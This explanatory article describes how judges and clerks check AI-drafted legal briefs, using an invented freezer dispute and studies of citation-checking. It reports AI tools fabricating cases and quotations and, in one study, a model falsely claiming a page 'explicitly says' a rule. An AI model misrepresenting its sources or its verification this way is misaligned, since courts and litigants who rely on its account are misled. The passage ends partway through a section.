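# How Judges and Other Busy Decision-Makers Check Opposing Legal Arguments Drafted by AI

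## How courts decide between opposing arguments without reading the whole record

In an adversarial legal system, such as that of the United States, each side of a dispute presents its own facts and legal arguments, and a neutral judge chooses between them. Much of this happens through briefs, the written arguments that each side files with the court and supports with citations. These citations refer either to authorities, meaning the cases, statutes and rules that state the law, or to the record, meaning all the evidence, filings and transcripts on which a ruling may rest. A record can run to thousands of pages, and a judge with many cases cannot read all of it for every ruling.

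Since the release of ChatGPT in November 2022, lawyers and people who represent themselves have increasingly used generative AI to draft their filings. These drafts can read well and still cite cases that don't exist or misstate what courts held in real ones. Decision-makers (judges, arbitrators and tribunal members, together with the clerks and staff attorneys who read for them) must work out which statements to trust, sometimes when both sides have used AI. No study found so far has tested sitting judges on opposing AI-drafted briefs. The available evidence comes from similar situations, and how far it applies to such briefs has to be judged separately for each one.

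### A contested motion, from filing to ruling

In an invented dispute, Coldline sold a walk-in freezer to Harbor Street Bakery. Their contract gave the bakery 30 days from discovering a defect to report it in writing. The freezer failed on March 28, the bakery lost its stock, and its written notice reached Coldline on April 20. The bakery sued, and Coldline now moves for summary judgment, which is a ruling without a trial. A federal court may grant it when the parties have no genuine dispute over any fact that matters and the law entitles the moving side to win.

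Coldline's lawyer argues in her opening brief that the bakery discovered the defect on March 3, which makes the notice 18 days late. She cites page 112 of the record, where the bakery's manager testified that he knew "something was off" with the compressor. A reference to the exact page or paragraph said to support a statement is called a pinpoint citation. For the law, she relies on *Alder v. Quince*, an appellate decision (invented, like the other cases in this dispute) that enforces notice deadlines strictly.

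The bakery's lawyer answers with an opposition brief. He dates the discovery to March 28 and cites page 114, where the manager went on to testify that a Coldline technician had visited on March 5 and told him the unit only needed a reset. As a fallback, he argues that Coldline knew about the compressor and that a seller's knowledge excuses late notice under *Brandt v. Osier*. Coldline's lawyer then files the final brief, a reply. Both lawyers used AI to draft their briefs.

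The record is 2,400 pages long. Page 1,870 contains the technician's service log for March 5, with the entry "compressor failing, told manager". Neither lawyer cites the entry, which would weaken the bakery's argument about the date of discovery and Coldline's argument about what the company knew.

The next steps take place in the judge's chambers, where they are less visible and vary from judge to judge. In a common arrangement, a law clerk or staff attorney reads both briefs in full, looks up the main authorities, opens the record at the cited pages and writes a bench memo, which summarizes and analyzes both sides' arguments. The judge reads the memo, some or all of the briefs, and the few cases and exhibits that seem likely to decide the outcome. A hearing may follow. Someone other than the judge often writes the first draft of the ruling. Lebovits (2026), in *AI and the Courts*, a New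 York judge's guide for judges and litigators, notes that judges have long relied on clerks, court attorneys and interns for first drafts, and that those writers sometimes make mistakes. In some courts a party also submits a proposed order, a draft ruling for the judge to sign or edit, and judges have signed some that contained false citations.

By the time the judge decides the freezer case, the 2,400-page record has been reduced to perhaps 60 pages of briefs and a ten-page memo. A clerk who checks every pinpoint citation will see pages 112 and 114 of the record but not page 1,870, because the briefs don't cite it.

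### The rules that permit partial reading

American courts do not treat it as a lapse when a judge decides a case without reading the whole record. Several rules make the parties responsible for finding the relevant material. The broadest is the principle of party presentation, under which the parties frame the issues and the court decides them.

The leading recent statement of the principle is the U.S. Supreme Court's *United States v. Sineneng-Smith* (2020). Evelyn Sineneng-Smith, an immigration consultant, appealed her convictions for encouraging noncitizens to remain in the country unlawfully. Her lawyers argued, among other things, that the First Amendment protected her own conduct. The appeals panel instead invited three outside organisations to argue that the statute was overbroad, meaning that it restricted too much of other people's speech. It gave them 20 minutes of oral argument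 and her counsel 10, then struck the provision down as overbroad. The Supreme Court unanimously vacated the judgment. Justice Ginsburg called the principle "supple, not ironclad", and a court may, for instance, correct a party's obvious miscalculation of a limitations period. But she based the principle on the premise that parties with competent lawyers know what is best for them and are responsible for presenting the facts and arguments that entitle them to relief.

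Federal Rule of Civil Procedure 56, which governs summary judgment, applies the same division of labour to evidence. A party who asserts that a fact is or is not in dispute must support the assertion, normally by citing particular parts of the record. Under Rule 56(c)(3), the court "need consider only the cited materials", though it may consider others.

Courts require parties to point to the specific evidence that supports their arguments. In one bankruptcy-related case, plaintiffs claimed that their summary-judgment brief rested on all the pleadings, documents and transcripts on file. The Tenth Circuit (2002), a federal appeals court, refused to treat that as a citation to anything. Attaching the right document may not be enough either. Carlton Fields' *preserving arguments hide the ball can be costly*, a law firm's note on appeals, describes a landowner who attached a deposition to his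 response but didn't hint in his memorandum at the argument he later based on it, and lost the point.

Appellate Rule 28 similarly requires an appellant's opening brief to cite the authorities and the parts of the record on which the appellant relies. The Tenth Circuit has applied this rule to a man who represented himself in a dispute over tax refunds. When the First Circuit declined to do a plaintiff's work for her, it explained that the effort would divert "precious judge-time" from litigants who had followed the rules.

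Nearly all these courts quote one sentence from the Seventh Circuit's *United States v. James C. Dunkel* (1991): "Judges are not like pigs, hunting for truffles buried in briefs." Dunkel had not paid his income taxes. Prosecutors argued that he had forfeited one objection to his trial because his appeal brief gave it only a single unreasoned paragraph among many other arguments. The judges agreed that a skeletal argument does not preserve an objection. But they reversed his conviction and ordered a new trial, because the government had forfeited this point by not raising it when the case was before the Supreme Court.

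The sentence originally concerned arguments in briefs, but later courts extended it to evidence in records. The Tenth Circuit did so in 2002 by replacing the word "briefs" with "records". The rule binds the government as well as private parties. When prosecutors faulted a trial judge for overlooking an argument, the Ninth Circuit (2022) answered that nobody could expect the judge to recall one paragraph of a 59-page opposition filed about four years earlier.

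Other countries divide the work between judges and lawyers differently. In a footnote to *Sineneng-Smith*, the Supreme Court quoted a 1960 comparison by the proceduralist Benjamin Kaplan. He wrote that the American system sets energetic lawyers against each other before "a detached judge", while the German system trusts a judge "of paternalistic bent" who cooperates with less combative lawyers. A judge in the German role has more opportunity to ask whether a service log exists. But the comparison is old, and Kaplan was describing who takes the lead in a case, not how many pages the judge reads.

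### What a signature stands for

All of this depends on someone having read the sources before the brief reached the court. The formal guarantee is the signature required by Federal Rule 11. By signing it, a lawyer or self-represented party certifies that, after a reasonable inquiry, the filing's legal arguments have a basis in existing law or in a serious argument for changing it, and that its factual claims have or are likely to have evidence behind them. The text of the rule does not require the signer to have read every cited case, but courts expect it. Lebovits cites *Noland v. Land of the Free*, in which a California appeals court warned that lawyers must personally read and authenticate the authorities they cite, and imposed $10,000 in sanctions over fabricated material in appellate briefs.

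Before AI drafting, the way people wrote briefs gave courts some reason to expect that someone had read the cited sources. To state what a court held, and on which page, a lawyer or an assistant usually had to find the decision and look at the page. Some copied citations from older briefs without reading the decisions, but an apt pinpoint citation was still decent evidence that someone had looked at the source. An AI system can produce the same citation, worded just as confidently, when nobody has opened the decision. Reading it becomes a separate step after drafting that takes extra time, and the brief looks the same if the lawyer skips it.

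Court systems have responded by restating lawyers' duty to check their filings. Williams (2026), in *From Process to Evidence*, a study of the rules and guidance for New York's courts, describes a model rule that took effect in June 2026 and that individual judges there may adopt. It requires users of AI to "carefully review" their filings and "independently ensure" that they contain no fabricated material. Williams objects that a lawyer's signature certifies that the review took place but cannot certify that it worked. Lawyers have little evidence about where a given tool tends to fail on a given task, so they don't know what to check most carefully, and their signatures mean only that they accept responsibility for whatever the tool produced. He cites *Withers v. City of Aberdeen*, a 2026 Mississippi case in which a lawyer filed hallucinated material even though the lawyer's firm had a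 written policy requiring independent verification of AI output.

Holding lawyers responsible for their briefs helps, since the threat of sanctions gives them a reason to check their work. It is less useful to a clerk comparing two signed briefs, because a signature identifies who is to blame for a false citation without helping the clerk find it.

### How much AI drafting reaches the courts

Shah and Levy (2026), in *Access to Justice in the Age of AI*, looked for AI-generated text in complaints, the documents that open federal civil cases. They took 200 complaints for each year from 2019 to 2026 from a public archive of federal filings and ran all 1,600 through a commercial detector made by Pangram Labs. The detector flagged one of the 800 complaints from 2019 to 2022 and 66 of the 800 later ones. The share flagged rose from 1.0% in 2023 to 3.5% in 2024, 10.5% in 2025 and 18.0% in early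 2026. The 2026 figure is based on 36 flagged complaints out of 200, so sampling error alone leaves a range of roughly 13% to 24%.

A detector can flag text that a person wrote, and it can miss text from an AI system, especially after a person has edited it. The single hit before 2023 is good evidence that this detector rarely flags human legal prose of that period, but it may treat other kinds of writing differently. *The uneven rise of AI-generated web content* (2026) shows that, for web pages from years before commercial language models existed, an open version of the Pangram detector gave a considerably higher estimate of AI text than the corrected one. Lebovits calls detection software "notoriously inaccurate" and adds that a skilled user can remove the telltale signs altogether.

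Shah and Levy also used a generous threshold, counting a complaint as a hit at any probability above zero. A hit does not show how much of the text AI wrote or whether anyone checked it. Georgetown Law's *A Response to Access to Justice in the Age of AI* objects to the reliance on detectors as a "suspect research method". The caution is fair, but the response wrongly describes the sample as filings by self-represented people only. The sample also included represented parties, and it probably included too few people without lawyers, because the volunteers who upload documents to the archive are disproportionately lawyers, journalists and researchers. If people without lawyers use AI more than lawyers do, the true share of complaints with AI text is higher than 18%.

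A different method gives a figure of the same order. In *The New Pro Se*, Cohen-Sasson (2026) measured the style of complaints by self-represented plaintiffs and set a threshold using complaints from before generative AI. Excluding complaints on standard forms, a net 13.9% of later ones were consistent with AI drafting. The flagged complaints had more citations for their length than the rest, which gives a reader more to check, and courts were more likely to dismiss them.

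Both studies cover complaints, not the briefs that lawyers file on a contested motion, and neither counts the cases in which both sides used AI, so it is unknown how common disputes like Coldline's are. Indirect evidence suggests that both sides are writing more. Shah and Levy found that in cases where the parties had lawyers, the number of docket entries (the filings, orders and hearings logged in a case) in the first 180 days of a case rose from 18.2 before generative AI to 22.5 by the second quarter of 2025. They think lawyers' use of AI may explain the increase, but their data are descriptive and cannot establish the cause.

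Judges and clerks have started to use AI tools too. For *Artificial Intelligence in Federal Courts*, Jaitley, Linna and colleagues (2026) emailed a survey in December 2025 to a random sample of 502 of the 1,738 federal judges in their study population, and 112 (22.3%) replied. Just over 60% of respondents had used at least one AI tool in their judicial work, but only 22.4% did so weekly or daily. Legal research was the most common purpose, at 30.0% for the judges themselves and 39.8% for others in their chambers, as reported by the judges. Document review followed, at 15.5% and 16.7%. Very few reported using AI to draft documents filed in cases (1.8%) or to inform decisions (4.5%).

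These numbers are less reliable than they seem. Judges with strong views on AI may have been more or less likely to reply, and only six appeals judges answered. Some answers were also inconsistent. About half the judges ticked "I don't use AI in my work", including fifteen who had just named a tool they used. Several did not know what their clerks were doing. One judge described a clerk who finished a memo and then, out of curiosity, asked an AI system for its own version, in which ten of the eleven cases cited were fake.

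### Five questions a reader may have to answer

Checking a brief involves several tasks, some of which allow much firmer answers than others. The table lists each task with an example from the freezer dispute.

| Question | In the freezer dispute | What kind of answer it has |
|---|---|---|
| Does the source exist? | The bakery's lawyer also cites *Fenn v. Talbot*, a case that no court ever decided. | Yes or no, from a case database or the record |
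| Does the quotation match the source? | Coldline's lawyer quotes *Alder* as enforcing deadlines "in every case". The judges wrote "in the ordinary case". | Yes or no, by comparing the words |
| Does the source support the claim? | *Brandt* excuses late notice if the seller knew of the defect and lost nothing by the delay. The bakery's lawyer cites it for knowledge alone. | Often clear from reading the source, with room for dispute at the edges |
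| Is anything important missing? | Neither lawyer cites the service log on page 1,870. | Checkable once somebody finds the missing item; its importance is a matter of judgment |
| Does the conclusion follow? | Did a manager who knew "something was off" thereby discover a defect? | Legal judgment |

A fabricated citation cites an authority that does not exist, as with *Fenn*, or a quotation that is not in its source, as with the altered line from *Alder*. The lawyer's citation of *Brandt* is unsupported, meaning that the source is real but does not say what the lawyer cites it for. An unsupported citation takes longer to catch because a search for the case name succeeds, and the reader then has to read the decision.

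Williams sorts mistakes in AI-assisted drafting by whether they are visible in the text. An error of commission is a false statement in the document, such as an invented case, a misquotation or a misstated holding, and a reader can check it against a source. An error of omission is a missing authority or fact. Nothing in the text points to it, and Williams argues that finding it requires redoing the work the tool was supposed to do. Lebovits gives the example of AI-generated papers in New York that ignore controlling decisions of the state's own appellate courts, though every citation in them may be genuine.

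A decision-maker with two briefs is in a somewhat better position than Williams's lone reviewer, because one side may supply what the other left out. For example, Coldline's lawyer never mentions *Brandt* in her opening brief, and the clerk learns of it from the opposition. The service log is an example of the limits of that help.

Accuracy is harder to define when the question is whether an argument's conclusion follows. A researcher can count invented cases and report a rate, but to score an answer on whether the manager "discovered" a defect on March 3, the researcher first needs the correct answer, and competent lawyers may disagree about it. Williams observes that ground truth in legal tasks is "rarely uncontested", since what counts as correct depends on the jurisdiction, existing doctrine and even a party's strategy. *Man and Machine* (Dyevre and Shahvaroughi, 2026), a review of research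 on AI and judicial decisions, concentrates on tools that predict whether a defendant will miss a court date or reoffend, partly because those outcomes offer comparatively clear benchmarks, whereas the legal correctness of an opinion is "intrinsically difficult to measure".

Researchers therefore have to use proxies to measure accuracy on contested questions. In one study that Williams discusses, law professors compared AI answers on contract law with answers by other professors and generally preferred the AI's, but the study did not establish how often either set of answers was right. Reversal on appeal is another possible proxy, but many rulings are never appealed, and those that are appealed are not a random sample. Suppose one judge grants Coldline's motion and another, given identical papers, sends the case to trial. Anyone can show both judges that *Fenn v. Talbot* does not exist, but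 which judge was right about March 3 may remain a matter of opinion at least until a higher court rules.

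## Checking that a citation exists, is quoted correctly and supports the claim

Anyone with a case database can check whether *Fenn v. Talbot* exists, and some judges want checks like that done before they consider whether an argument is right. The legal-writing author Bryan Garner recounts in *Bryan Garner on the discipline of getting caught* how Judge Guido Calabresi of the Second Circuit, a federal appeals court, once described his chambers' routine. His law clerks start every brief with its citations. They give each authority a kind of grade, based on whether the lawyers quoted it accurately and whether it supports their claim. The judge reads the arguments only after that.

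Garner adds that many judges quietly grade lawyers in this way, and that a brief with misquotations or dubious citations never fully regains its credibility. He cites no survey to support this and describes only one judge's routine. Neither man reports how many bad citations the clerks catch or miss.

A full citation check has four steps. The clerk looks up the authority, searches it for the quoted words, reads the cited page to see whether it supports the claim, and checks whether the authority is still good law, meaning that no later decision or statute has undone it. The later steps generally take more work, though nobody seems to have published how long any of them takes. The clerk needs only one line of text to look up a case, but has to understand both the case and the claim to judge whether the cited page supports it.

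The clerk checking this paragraph from the bakery's opposition brief will find something at several of the steps. The cases and the reporter (a published series of court decisions, here "St. Rep.") are invented.

> A seller that knows of a defect cannot rely on a notice deadline. *Fenn v. Talbot*, 88 St. Rep. 410, 415. As the court held in *Brandt v. Osier*, 71 St. Rep. 203, 209, "a seller who knew of the defect may not complain that notice came late." The time for notice begins only when the buyer learns the cause of the failure. *Pell v. Varga*, 54 St. Rep. 12, 19. Here, Coldline's technician told the manager on March 5 that the unit "only needed a reset." Record 114.

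The numbers after *Fenn* mean that the decision begins on page 410 of volume 88 and that the supporting passage is on page 415.

### Looking up the authority

The clerk enters the volume and page into a database and compares the case name it returns with the one in the brief. Page 410 of volume 88 is in the middle of a zoning decision, and a search for the names Fenn and Talbot finds nothing. *Brandt* and *Pell* are at the volumes and pages the lawyer cited.

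Comparing the names is necessary because an invented case can be cited with a real case's database number. Liu, Stammbach and Henderson (2026), in *Who Checks the Citations?*, describe a Pennsylvania lawyer who cited *Tinch v. Video Industrial Services* with a number from Westlaw, a subscription database, that belonged to an unrelated New York decision. A clerk who checked only that the number matched a real decision would have accepted the citation.

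Software is good at checking citations. Liu and colleagues planted errors in excerpts from real appellate briefs and had AI systems with search tools look for them. Every model except the smallest found more than 80% of the non-existent cases and more than 80% of the mismatched names.

False alarms are a bigger problem, because free databases have gaps. The test included 132 genuine citations for which a lookup in CourtListener, a free archive of American court opinions, returned nothing. Gemini 2.5 Flash, one of the weaker models, flagged 65.9% of them as hallucinated, and GPT-5 flagged 25.0%. GPT-5 confirmed another 40 citations by searching elsewhere. Commercial databases have better coverage, but their providers can charge up to $100 per query. In Canada, where one free database holds nearly all recent judgments, an Ontario tribunal could describe the same check as a simple search.

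When a lookup fails, the clerk still has to work out why. *Jimenez-Fogarty v. Fogarty*, a federal case in New York, offers one way to classify the failures. In April 2026 Magistrate Judge Gabriel Gorenstein fined the plaintiff's lawyer, Tricia Lindsay, $2,500 for two briefs that cited invented cases. *Court Finds AI Hallucinations in Filing by Former State Senate Candidate*, a post on the legal blog The Volokh Conspiracy, reproduces his definition of "fabricated". It covered cases that nobody could find by name, and citations that led somewhere else and had nothing to do with the claim. He excluded real, supportive cases with a wrong volume or page number, since those could be typing errors, and correct citations under a wrong case name. He also excluded real cases on the right topic whose holdings Lindsay had completely mischaracterized, although he called such citations "grossly misleading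 and perhaps deserving of sanctions".

Lindsay had told the court that she manually checks case names and reporter citations against legal databases. Gorenstein found that she could not have done so for these briefs, because the check would have exposed the citations at once.

His definition made the sanction easy to defend, but it left the unsupported citations in the same briefs uncounted. A New York appellate court also counted only the fabrications. The New York State Bar Association's *New York State Law Digest* (2026) quotes its finding that one litigant's five filings contained at least 23 fabricated cases and "many other" misrepresentations of real ones. Public tallies of AI errors in court probably undercount misrepresentations too. *Commit or Abstain?* (2026), a paper on AI and missing legal authority, reports that one tracker lists 2,203 court matters, 1,264 of them from 2026.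 That total is little help in estimating how many real cases lawyers misdescribed.

The number of invented cases that reach the lookup depends partly on the drafting tool. Liu and colleagues gave 92 legal drafting prompts to eight generations of ChatGPT's default free model and checked the more than 8,000 case citations they produced. About 25% were false in the earliest models, 1.23% in the best version of GPT-4o from 2024, and 6.57% in GPT-5.1 from late 2025. No lawyer had reviewed this output, and later models may do better or worse. The researchers counted every mismatch between name and number as false, including some that Gorenstein would have excused.

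### Searching for the quoted words

The clerk next copies the words between the quotation marks and searches for them in the decision. This search needs no AI, and it exposes the altered line from *Alder* in Coldline's brief. To test this step, Liu and colleagues replaced one or two words in a quotation with synonyms, so that "falls within those carve-outs" became "resides within those exclusions". GPT-5 found 95.2% of these changes. An ordinary text comparison should find all of them if it has the full text of the opinion.

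A strict comparison also flags honest quotations, because lawyers put changed letters in brackets and mark omissions with dots. An article from the Legal Writing Institute describes another practice, proposed by the lawyer Jack Metzler, of adding "(cleaned up)" after a quotation so that the writer can silently remove brackets, dots, inner quotation marks and internal citations. A clerk can avoid many of these false alarms by searching for a distinctive run of five or six words instead of the whole quotation, but may then miss a change elsewhere in the sentence.

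The bakery's quotation from *Brandt* passes because the words appear on page 209 exactly as the brief gives them. The clerk finds no misquotation in the claim about *Pell* either, but only because it contains no quoted words to search for.

The Delaware case *Leiske v. Kidd* shows how an error can escape this search even after someone has found it. The dispute, over advance payment of legal fees, was in the Court of Chancery, which hears corporate cases. On January 22, 2026, the plaintiffs filed a brief that a partner at a large firm had partly drafted with generative AI. Five days later, the defendants pointed out that it contained fictitious citations, fabricated quotations and invented legal propositions. The partner filed a corrected version the next day. It deleted the quotation marks but kept the false statements inside them, according to a July order by Vice Chancellor Lori Will (2026)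 in *Kevin Leiske et al. v. Robert Gregory Kidd et al*.

One of the surviving statements cited *Perconti v. Thornton Oil Corp.* for the idea that Delaware courts recognize that fiduciaries' financial interests are almost always aligned with those of the entities they serve. *Perconti* concerns the use of corporate funds for personal benefit, and Will did not find that idea in it. When the defendants complained again, the partner replied that the cited authorities were real and supported his arguments. A database lookup would have confirmed that they were real. But with the quotation marks gone, only someone who opened *Perconti* could see that it did not support the statement.

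Will ruled on sanctions on November 13, 2026. She rejected the argument that it was enough for the cases to be real or for the propositions to agree with general principles of law, according to Legal 500's *Law Firm Escapes Sanctions By Having Clear Policy For Use Of AI* (2026). A lawyer who learns of AI errors must go back to the decisions and may not "leave a fabricated legal synthesis in place". The partner had to pay $2,500. The firm paid nothing because it had a policy requiring experienced lawyers to review AI output. Krebs's *Richards Layton Atty Fined For AI Gaffe, Firm Not Sanctioned* (2026) also reported that the firm avoided sanctions.

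This brief had nominally been through a citation check before filing, which the partner had delegated to a junior lawyer and a paralegal. In the July order, Will asked what instructions they had received, which databases they had used, and whether the paralegal's corrections had made it into the final brief. It is reasonable to ask the same questions whenever a lawyer says that someone checked the citations.

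### Reading the cited page

The bakery's lawyer quoted a sentence from page 209 of *Brandt* but left out the condition that followed, "where the delay cost the seller nothing," and put a full stop where the court had a comma. The case is real and the quoted words are accurate, but the decision does not support the claim that knowledge alone excuses late notice. The clerk learns this by reading one more line, but in other decisions the condition can be three pages earlier or in a footnote.

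Even a sentence quoted in full can mislead a reader who doesn't know its role in the opinion. It may come from a dissent, or describe an argument that the judge goes on to reject. *Legal LLM Hallucination Should Be Evaluated as Failure of Legal Warrant* (2026), a position paper, argues that whether an authority supports a claim depends on jurisdiction, date, forum, procedural stage and the status of the source, as well as its wording. Suppose that *Brandt* came after a trial in which the jury had found that the seller knew of the defect. The bakery is only opposing summary judgment, so it has to show a genuine dispute about what Coldline knew, not prove it. A clerk who reads only the quotation from *Brandt* won't see that difference.

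Courts that read the cited authorities find errors. The U.S. District Court for the Eastern District of Pennsylvania reviewed IBSpot.com's motion to dismiss and identified eight places where the company's lawyers had cited authorities that did not support their propositions, came from the wrong jurisdiction or did not contain the quoted words. The other side's response had flagged one bad quotation. Some courts also try to make citations faster to check. Liu and colleagues cite an Ohio federal court that warned a lawyer it would disregard case citations without a pinpoint page.

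*Is this Citation on Point?* (Verma, 2026) has the best measurement of how well software performs this step. Verma, a researcher at Bloomberg, took about 2,000 citations from court opinions and 750 from briefs and altered some of them. In the easiest version of the test, he replaced the cited case with one from an unrelated document. In the hardest, he kept the case and changed only the pinpoint page. He then gave 14 configurations of OpenAI, Anthropic and Google models the passage and the text of the cited page, or of the whole decision if there was no pinpoint, and asked whether the citation was on point.

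The models caught 93% to 100% of the unrelated cases. When only the page was wrong, they caught 37% to 61% of the errors in court opinions and 52% to 83% in briefs. The table gives the wrong-page results for four of the models and the share of valid citations that each wrongly flagged.

| Model | Opinions: wrong pages caught | Opinions: valid citations flagged | Briefs: wrong pages caught | Briefs: valid citations flagged |
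|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-4o | 60.6% | 34.9% | 79.6% | 50.8% |
| GPT-5.4 with extended reasoning | 59.8% | 13.1% | 82.0% | 14.4% |
| Claude Opus 4.6 | 36.5% | 4.1% | 54.0% | 5.4% |
| Gemini 3.1 Pro | 56.3% | 11.0% | 82.7% | 11.9% |

Newer models were not reliably better. GPT-5.4 without extended reasoning did worse than GPT-5, and Claude Opus 4.6 caught fewer wrong pages than two smaller models from the same company. Verma also tried a stricter prompt, which told the models to look for the quoted words and not to accept a page just because it was on the right topic. With this prompt, the models caught more errors, by 10 to 28 percentage points in opinions and 7 to 36 in briefs, but they also flagged more valid citations, in one case by nearly 25 points. He concludes that the prompt made the models more likely to flag any citation, whether or not it was valid.

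His analysis of the misses explains much of this. In one case, the brief-like passage quoted a decision about a casino owned by Donald Trump for the rule that courts must read statements in context. The rule is on page 364, but Verma changed the citation to page 371, where the court discusses competition among Atlantic City hotels. GPT-5 accepted the citation and wrongly claimed that the page "explicitly says" something close to the rule. It invented a similar justification for about two-thirds of the wrong pages it missed. A clerk who reads only the explanation would come away more confident in a bad citation than before.

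In 92% of the misses that involved a direct quotation, the quoted words did not appear on the cited page. A text search of that page would have caught most of them. This is a good reason to check quotations first with simple software and leave paraphrased claims to the AI model or the clerk.

Liu and colleagues got a similar result with a different setup. GPT-5 found 52.8% of the wrong page numbers they had planted, but 83.2% of the citations where they had altered the description of the court's holding. They attribute the low figure for page numbers to missing data, since 19.9% of the opinions their systems retrieved had no usable text or no page numbers. Missing data can't explain the misses in Verma's test, because those models were given the right text.

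Of the two figures, 83.2% is probably more relevant to a decision-maker. A wrong page number is often harmless because the case supports the claim elsewhere, whereas a false statement of a holding can change the outcome. But many of the planted misstatements were plain reversals or additions. A model drafting a brief writes its claim to suit the case it is citing, so its errors may be closer to the original and harder to spot.

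People don't always agree on whether a citation supports a claim. When Verma had three legal analysts label the same ten citations from each collection, all three agreed on nine from the opinions and eight from the briefs. The analysts also disagreed with his labels about 12% to 16% of the time, so some of the "wrong" pages may support their claims, and the models' true catch rates may be slightly higher. Both studies altered text that people had written, so the rates give only some idea of what a software check of an AI-drafted brief would miss. Neither study measured how many errors a law clerk misses under ordinary working conditions, so the rates don't show whether a clerk would do better.

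### Asking whether the authority is still good law

*Pell v. Varga* has passed every check so far. The decision exists, and on page 19 the court did hold that the time for notice begins when the buyer learns the cause of a failure. But six years later, the highest court in this invented state overruled *Pell* and held that time runs from discovery of the defect, whatever its cause. Reading *Pell* alone would not reveal this, because the overruling did not change its text.

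To find out whether a case is still good law, the clerk needs a citator, a service that lists the later decisions citing the case and marks those that reversed, overruled or criticized it. The best-known citators belong to the commercial databases Westlaw and Lexis. A court with a subscription can check a case quickly, but a warning mark often leads to more reading, because a later court may have rejected only part of the decision. Liu and colleagues note that the free collections available to people without a subscription, such as CourtListener, carry no information about whether a precedent is still good law.

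Checking whether a case is still good law is the least studied of the four steps. Liu and colleagues planted five types of error, but none involved overruled cases, and Verma says his test leaves out later treatment by other courts. He did run some small trials that replaced the right case with a closely related one, such as a case that had criticized or distinguished it. The preliminary results suggest that these errors are even harder for models to detect than a wrong page number.

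### Citations to the record

The last sentence of the bakery's paragraph cites testimony. The clerk checks this citation the same way, except that the record isn't in a commercial database and there is no need to check whether it is still good law. The clerk opens page 114 and finds that the quotation is accurate and the testimony supports the sentence. The service log on page 1,870 contradicts it, but the clerk won't find the log by checking citations because none refers to that page.

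AI-drafted filings can rely on invented evidence or quotations even when every case they cite is genuine. In Bloomberg Law's *AI Slop Filings Show Lawyers Must Do More Than Check Citations* (2026), two litigators describe an opposition brief that cited genuine cases but relied on a lawyer's declaration that did not exist, and a breach of contract lawsuit that quoted provisions found nowhere in the contract. These are complaints about opponents, and the litigators inferred from the documents that AI had written them. Still, a reader can easily confirm both errors by looking for the declaration and searching the contract, while a check limited to case law would miss them.

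### Errors from legal research tools

Many lawyers now draft with retrieval-augmented generation tools, which search a legal database and have a language model write an answer from the documents found. Some vendors marketed their tools as free of hallucinations. In the standard test, published in 2025, Magesh and colleagues fixed their methods in advance and put legal queries to several commercial products. The tools hallucinated on 17% to 33% of queries, according to the summary in *Commit or Abstain?*. An answer failed if it was wrong or if its cited source did not support it. An earlier study had found hallucination rates of at least 58% for general-purpose models.

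No independent test from 2025 or 2026 appears to have repeated the exercise on the current Westlaw and Lexis tools. *How Much Do Legal RAG Systems Still Hallucinate?* (2026), an August study of hallucination in retrieval systems, still introduces the problem by citing Magesh and colleagues' finding that about one query in six went wrong. The products may have changed since that finding, so the old range may not match their present error rate. It also doesn't measure the share of bad citations in a brief, because it is a share of queries, and a lawyer may discard a poor answer before using it.

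Lawyers' reports suggest that AI research tools can be expected to cite real cases that do not say what the tools claim. In *How Can AI Augment Access to Justice?* (2025), an interview study of public defenders, one participant said this often happened when asking the Westlaw and Lexis tools questions such as whether Missouri recognizes temporary insanity as a defense, though the answers sounded reasonable. *Commit or Abstain?* mentions filings before a federal court in October 2026 by someone who admitted relying on propositions from Westlaw's AI tool without verifying them.

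In *Jimenez-Fogarty*, Lindsay suggested that Lexis's AI features might have produced the non-existent cases she cited. Extracts in The Volokh Conspiracy show that Gorenstein rejected this because he had no evidence that any established research platform generates fabricated citations, and Lindsay offered no example. His finding is compatible with the public defender's experience, because a tool that draws on a database of real decisions is less likely to invent one but can still misdescribe what it retrieves.

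If a lawyer used a general chatbot and skipped the checking, there is a fair chance that some case in the brief won't exist, which gives the clerk a reason to doubt the rest. An equally careless lawyer who used a research tool may file a brief in which every case exists, so a clerk who finds them all still can't assume that the lawyer checked them. As tools improve, Garner expects the typical error to be less often an invented case and more often a trimmed quotation or a real case "stretched past its holding", both of which were common long before AI.

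### Citation-checking software

Companies now sell software that automates some or all of these steps. An experimental checker built by Liu and colleagues extracts each case citation from a passage, together with any quotation and the claim attached to it. It keeps a list that marks each item as correct, hallucinated or pending. After each action, it updates the list and chooses the next action, such as looking up a citation, searching the web, or opening a decision and searching inside it. It stops when it has settled every item or taken 30 steps.

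With GPT-5 as its model, the checker found 84.4% of the planted errors, but only 40.8% of the passages it flagged contained one. Claude Code, a commercial AI agent that the researchers ran with the model Opus 4.8, found fewer of the errors (62.8%), but 76.1% of the passages it flagged contained one. Checking was slow even on short excerpts, which typically held two citations. GPT-5 took 15.3 steps on average and reached the limit of 30 in 29.5% of cases, sometimes because it kept repeating a failed search. The longest brief the researchers collected had 193 pages and more than 1,000 citations.

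The checker also flagged over ten citation mistakes that nobody had planted. Lawyers had made them between 2012 and 2021, before ChatGPT was released.

No independent measurement of a commercial checker's miss rate has turned up. The vendor Counsel Stack advertises checks against more than 29 million references, but that figure is the size of its database, not its error rate. Legaltech Hub's *AI Writes the Brief, AI Checks the Brief. What Could Go Wrong?* calls the failure rate of such products nearly impossible to measure, because a missed error comes to light only if someone else catches it. That is true of live filings, but a court considering buying a checker could plant known errors in old briefs and count how many the checker finds, as Liu and colleagues did.

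A court should also ask how many false alarms the checker raises, since bad citations are usually a minority. Suppose a brief has 40 pinpoint citations, two of which give a page that doesn't support the claim. At the rates Verma measured on briefs, GPT-5.4 with extended reasoning would on average flag 1.6 of the two bad citations (82%) and 5.5 of the 38 good ones (14.4%). The clerk would have about seven pages to open instead of 40, but fewer than a quarter of the flags would be right. If the model catches or misses each bad citation independently, there is also roughly a one-in-three chance that at least one is among the 33 citations the clerk never opens.

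## How much a partial check can catch

A clerk who doesn't have time to check all 60 citations in a brief can check five or ten. Whether this spot check finds a bad citation depends mostly on how many of the 60 are bad.

In February 2026, Judge Failla sanctioned a lawyer, Steven Feldman, in *Flycatcher Corp. v. Affable Avenue LLC*. A toy company had sued his client for trademark infringement in a New York federal court, and he had filed a brief asking the judge to dismiss the claims. Of the 60 cases he cited, 14 did not exist. Joel MacMull, who represented another defendant, also reported that eight real cases did not contain the words Feldman had quoted from them.

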